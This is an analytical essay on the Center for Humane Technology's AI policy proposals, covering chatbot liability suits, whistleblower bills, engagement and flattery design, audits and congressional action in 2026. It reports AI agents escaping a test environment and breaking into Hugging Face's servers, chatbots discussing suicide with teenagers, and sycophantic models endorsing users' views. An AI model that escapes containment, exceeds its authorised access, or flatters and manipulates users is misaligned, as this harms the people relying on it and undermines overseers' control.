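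Law professor Eric Goldman called that conclusion plainly wrong in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because stringing words together is speech. He thought the judge could reasonably have asked who was speaking, but not whether there was speech. He also called the line between an app's design and its ideas illusory, because one cannot discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

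Goldman's second point is right about some features and wrong about others. A court can decide without reading any conversations whether an app should check ages or let users report problems, but it cannot judge a chatbot's claims to be human or declarations of love that way, because those features consist of words. The ruling is therefore least secure for these features, which are the kind of engagement-driven design that most concerns CHT.

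No higher court reviewed any of this. Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. JURIST reported that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, and that the companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

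Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so that the family can still win if a court rejects strict liability.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the company will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impossible or too expensive. It could still argue that cutting off these conversations would have made ChatGPT less useful or left some people in distress without help.

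*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported that OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. Under ordinary product liability principles, that defence is much weaker when the misuse is foreseeable. OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. The figure came out after Adam's death, but it suggests such conversations were common enough for the company to plan for them.

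In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) names *Raine* among them. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings there as a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI lost that argument in Florida, but a California judge is free to accept it. Lawyers also expect OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech. It might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from claims over what other people post. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these defences yet.

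The litigation widened in October 2026, when Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints in two days, including separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about its products' safety, and they cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company wanted to increase engagement and dependence. Consumer protection law generally covers services as well as products, so the states may be able to win without settling whether AI is a product, the question CHT has focused on.

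### State bills and preemption

Most of the states' known activity on liability has taken place in court, and it is unclear how much their legislatures have done. *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (2025), from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, counted 11 such bills by 12 March 2025. There appears to be no follow-up count of how many became law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling legislators that courts did not know whether to treat AI models as products, which suggests that few states, if any, had resolved the question by statute.

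The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers general-purpose models that could kill or seriously injure people, or disrupt critical infrastructure, if they operated without human control. Courts would ask whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, and whether the developer had tested it properly and protected it against misuse. Developers would have to keep their safety records for at least six years, and if the records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. A company could not defend itself by saying the model had acted on its own.

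The bill is much clearer about open-weight models than CHT's framework is. A developer escapes responsibility for someone else's changes only if it proves that the changes caused the harm and altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. Changes that it should have known the release would make possible, such as the removal of Llama 2's safety controls, are not a defense. Many legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by the time the institute published the bill, so its first real opportunity will be in 2027.

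Congress could override such state laws with a federal law, which is called preemption. Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill that July. Congress is still considering a national AI law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, opens with rules for governing frontier AI. Any national law's effect on state lawsuits would depend on the wording of its preemption clause.

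The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. CHT praised the bill without mentioning this provision, so its praise is only indirect evidence of its position on preemption. CHT also promotes its framework to policymakers across the country, and would lose much of that work if Congress overrode the laws states passed.

### When the developer has no money

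A developer that is clearly liable may still be unable to pay. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Injured people usually rank behind secured lenders in an American bankruptcy. Even if no other creditor took anything, $32 million would compensate only 16 people at the $2 million per serious harm assumed in the triage example.

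Limited assets also weaken liability as a deterrent. A startup with $30 million loses the same amount whether its product does $30 million of harm or $300 million, so it has little financial reason to prevent the additional harm. CHT relies on damages to change companies' incentives, but damages have the least effect on a small company that is risking everything to grow quickly.

One solution is to sue a richer company that helped build the product. Garcia sued Google, which had supplied Character.AI with computing power. In 2024, Google also rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its model in a $2.7 billion deal. Conway ruled that Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. Goldman feared that this reasoning would make any company that supplies a model responsible for whatever others build with it, and that suppliers would then stop letting others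 build on their models.

The AI LEAD Act would let an injured person recover damages from a deployer when the developer is insolvent. This would help a patient harmed by a triage system that a hospital had bought from a failed startup, but Character.AI both developed and ran its chatbots, so there is no separate deployer to recover from. The Future of Life Institute's bill would go further by making every company in the supply chain jointly liable if it was a direct enough cause of the harm.

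### CHT's influence

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) made its best-documented contribution to *Garcia*. CHT's *Litigation Case Study* describes how its staff, as expert consultants to Garcia's lawyers, explained Character.AI's technology, researched the risks of similar chatbots and helped develop the argument that competition between companies had led to a dangerous design. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, confirmed the consulting role in a press release. CHT's role in *Raine*, if any, is less clear, although the Tech Justice Law Project also represents that family.

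Jane Doe told the Senate that learning about Garcia had given her the courage to sue, and the AI LEAD Act's findings refer to the deaths of teenagers whom chatbots had exploited. So CHT probably contributed to the bill indirectly, by helping with the Garcia lawsuit, which first brought these deaths to national attention.

CHT overstates some of what the case achieved. When Judge Conway kept Character.AI's founders in the suit, she gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had authority over them, and let them renew their objection in 90 days. CHT says that she "pierced the corporate veil", which would mean that she held the founders personally answerable for their company. CHT also says that the chatbot bills introduced in seven states in 2025 directly reflect a change in public debate that cases like Garcia's brought about. That may be partly true, but legislators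 had plenty of other reasons to worry about chatbots.

There is less evidence that CHT directly shaped the AI LEAD Act. The bill defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system, which closely matches CHT's 2024 definition. The drafters may have taken it from CHT, or both may have used an older text, since legislative drafters often copy definitions. CHT said it looked forward to "working further" with the two senators, which implies some earlier contact. But it did not claim to have drafted anything, and it is not among the 12 endorsers listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Both organisations that represented Garcia are on that list.

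The Center for Humane Technology's claim to have shifted the wider debate is the hardest to support. The center cites a 2024 Senate Judiciary hearing at which Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, recommended liability for AI companies. Neither of the statements it quotes credits the center with the idea. The Senate had devoted one of its 2023 Insight Forums to privacy and liability before the center published its framework, and other groups were developing their own proposals. At the 2025 hearing, Hawley blamed engagement and profit in terms that Tristan Harris might have used, but he attributed the point to two whistleblowers from Meta.

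## What does the Center propose on whistleblowers, engagement and the speed of development?

Product liability mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt. In 2026 the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) also published proposals meant to take effect before that. Its *AI Roadmap*, released in April, sets out seven principles, covering safety and transparency, the duty of care, human well-being, work, rights, international limits and the balance of power. Under each one, CHT proposes changes to social norms, laws and product design. Its *AI Legislative Guide* turns much of this into advice for lawmakers' offices.

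The guide gives offices polling figures and suggested talking points alongside its policy solutions, but it does not say which models should need testing or which agency should be in charge. It leaves those details to bills in Congress and the states. Harris promoted the Roadmap in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, an episode of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) podcast, and left most of the specifics to Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, and Pete Furlong, its senior policy analyst.

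### Protection for whistleblowers

In the guide, CHT calls AI company employees "the earliest warning system for AI harms" and blames harsh nondisclosure agreements for their silence. The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They add that most laws for private-sector whistleblowers protect reports of lawbreaking, but that many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal.

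Furlong cited a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley as a sign of progress on this problem. Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing employees and independent contractors, current or former, for reporting certain problems with AI.

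It protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. It also protects reports of an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The worker must reasonably believe the problem exists, but doesn't have to be right. The worker can report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it.

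A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if there was no final decision within 180 days. The bill's burden of proof comes from aviation whistleblower law. The worker would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

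The bill would not protect warnings to the press or the public, so it would not have covered the public warning Kokotajlo wanted to be free to make, although its supporters use his case to argue for it. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, would protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. It would also allow a court to intervene once there was reasonable cause to believe an employer had retaliated. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) points out that speed matters for foreign staff, who may lose their visas along with their jobs.

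The main objection is that AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. A careless leak could help someone steal a model, which the bill treats as a danger. Protecting only reports made inside the company or to the government addresses much of this concern, but AIWI's amendment would raise it again. Companies might also complain that "substantial and specific danger" is vague, but Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase for government whistleblowers for decades.

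The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. There appears to be no report that either version had become law by early December.

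California already has a narrower law, SB 53, passed in 2025. It protects a warning about a danger only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Grassley's bill would cover an engineer who warned that a model might help someone poison a dozen people, but SB 53 probably would not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which workers qualify. The final law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

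### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

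Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate a serious incident. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

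It is unclear whether Grassley's bill would have protected any of them, because a court would need to know what they reported. The bill protects reports that the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Information about the Hugging Face break-in could easily concern such a danger, but a technical discussion of monitoring might not qualify as a report that the company failed to respond to it.

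Who received the information would also matter. METR is neither a regulator nor part of Congress. Korbak could argue that METR's investigators were working for OpenAI and had authority to look into the problem, which would make them a protected internal channel. OpenAI could answer that METR is independent. Balesni would have a harder case if the company fired him for sharing material with its competitors, because the bill doesn't protect such sharing.

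If one of the fired researchers had made a protected report, the case would depend on OpenAI's motive. The company would have to show that it would have fired the researcher over the policy breach alone, and it has not said publicly what the breach was. A claim under SB 53, which is already in force, would raise similar questions and would also depend on whether the researcher worked in California and whether the danger met that law's higher threshold.

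The case shows a gap between CHT's requests for whistleblower protection and for outside audits of AI companies. Auditors depend on employees speaking to them frankly, so a whistleblower law that didn't protect those conversations would weaken the audits.

### Limits on human-like and engaging design

Harris argued that advertising makes social media companies compete for attention. Chatbots earn money differently, so CHT has changed the argument. In the Roadmap, CHT says that emotionally dependent users chat more, which gives companies more data and makes their products more powerful. Carlton calls this a "race to intimacy". She points to chatbots that speak in the first person, invent backstories, display an ellipsis as if they were thinking, agree with whatever the user believes and try to keep the conversation going.

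CHT asks lawmakers to set design standards that limit flattery, protect users' data and restrict human-like and engagement-maximising features for minors. It also wants chatbots in high-risk settings such as therapy to be rigorously tested and to work under licensed professionals. On the podcast, Harris went further than his staff and proposed a law named after *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his AI system. The law would allow "no anthropomorphic design", and he did not limit it to children.

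Research supports CHT's concern about flattery better than its concern about human-like design. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that gives people what they rate highly could therefore end up with a product that flatters them.

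The evidence on human-like design is more mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The randomly assigned voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, though the advantage faded among heavy users. This finding does not fit well with CHT's statement in the guide that research shows human-like designs lead to bad outcomes.

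The guide also cites OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users show signs of mania, psychosis or other mental health emergencies each week. The estimate is a good reason to design for these users, but it does not establish how many became ill because of ChatGPT, since any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell.

OpenAI denies that it designs ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared more about whether people got what they came for than about time or clicks. Even if that is true, it answers only part of CHT's complaint, because a chatbot can develop the flattering behaviour CHT objects to without its developer aiming for longer conversations. Earlier that year, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight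 to users' short-term feedback. A rule against maximising engagement could miss this kind of flattery, which a standard that tested for it directly would catch.

States have moved faster to require safety procedures than to regulate chatbots' personalities. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One, known as Adam's Law, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits of child safety. Another bars platforms from giving under-16s autoplay, personalised feeds and other features it classes as addictive. These laws meet several of CHT's requests for minors, but crisis protocols and parental controls do not stop a chatbot from flattering a teenager or professing love. Rules on what a chatbot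 says about itself would also face the free speech arguments that Character.AI raised in court.

### Testing, audits and the race

CHT wants developers to test their systems and manage the risks before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Independent auditors would check the results under schemes adapted from finance and consumer product safety, so that companies no longer "grade their own homework". Furlong said the standards should be rigorous and ongoing, not a "checkbox".

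Testing before release would slow companies down only when a test took time or a model failed it. It would also miss accidents during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only to finished products would have come too late.

California has begun building the auditing system CHT wants. Lau and colleagues report that Newsom signed laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that includes external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. The accord resembles CHT's proposal in form, but it is voluntary, and CHT's main argument is that voluntary promises fail when competition intensifies.

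Harris repeated that argument in April on CHT's podcast, saying that the industry was taking "the most reckless path" and that only laws could bind every competitor at once. He also wants to require licences for AI agents and to ban AI from sensitive infrastructure unless someone can verify that the AI is controllable. He thinks believing that the race is inevitable helps bring about the bad outcome, because people who believe this stop trying to prevent that outcome.

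Events in September partly contradicted Harris by showing that companies can slow down without a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access to its systems. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. But Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay without making similar commitments, and four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating. The lawsuit helps Harris's case, because companies that agree to slow down take a legal risk they would not face if Congress required it.

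An American law would not bind China, and critics say American restraint would let China take the lead. When CHT's podcast producer raised this objection, Carlton replied that most state bills deal with things like chatbots, and asked how a chatbot helps the United States compete with China. Furlong added that the goal should be a race towards safe products. Harris has argued in other interviews that the United States beat China to social media but ended up weaker because it governed the technology badly.

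These replies work for consumer products, because limiting flattery in a companion app would not weaken the United States militarily or scientifically. They are much weaker for limits on the most capable models, because those models might also help with weapons, cyberattacks or further AI research. Harris's own argument that a company that holds back loses to its rivals may also apply to countries.

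CHT answers that the strictest limits should be international. The Roadmap argues that runaway development is in no nation's interest, because AI that escapes human control or escalates a conflict faster than people can respond would endanger every country. That gives governments a reason to negotiate, but each would still need to know that the others were complying. In its summary of this principle, CHT does not specify which capabilities to limit or how to verify compliance. Until governments settle those questions, the objection about China remains a strong argument against a long American pause. It is a weaker argument against a few weeks of testing, which would reduce any American lead only slightly and could reveal that a model endangers the United States itself.

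### Where Congress stands

Congress has not adopted any of these safety requests, despite strong interest in the autumn of 2026. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft with a duty of care and a government power to block unsafe models, both close to what CHT wants. The draft would also override state AI laws, which CHT would find hard to accept because Furlong says the country needs both state and federal rules.

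By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that he was frustrated and that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill. Any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and January, and there appears to be no report of one so far.

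Lau and colleagues also report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. One was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, sponsored by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 29 September, and Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The other may have been Republican John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, which the Senate declined to speed up, according to *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026).

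Unanimous consent fails if a single senator objects, so neither defeat shows that a majority opposed the bill. The defeats left supporters with the slower route through committees and floor votes, where party leaders control the timetable. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing those leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

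In July, House members of both parties introduced a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they took it from the broader Great American AI Act. It is the closest House counterpart to CHT's request for independent audits. Like Grassley's and Warner's bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.
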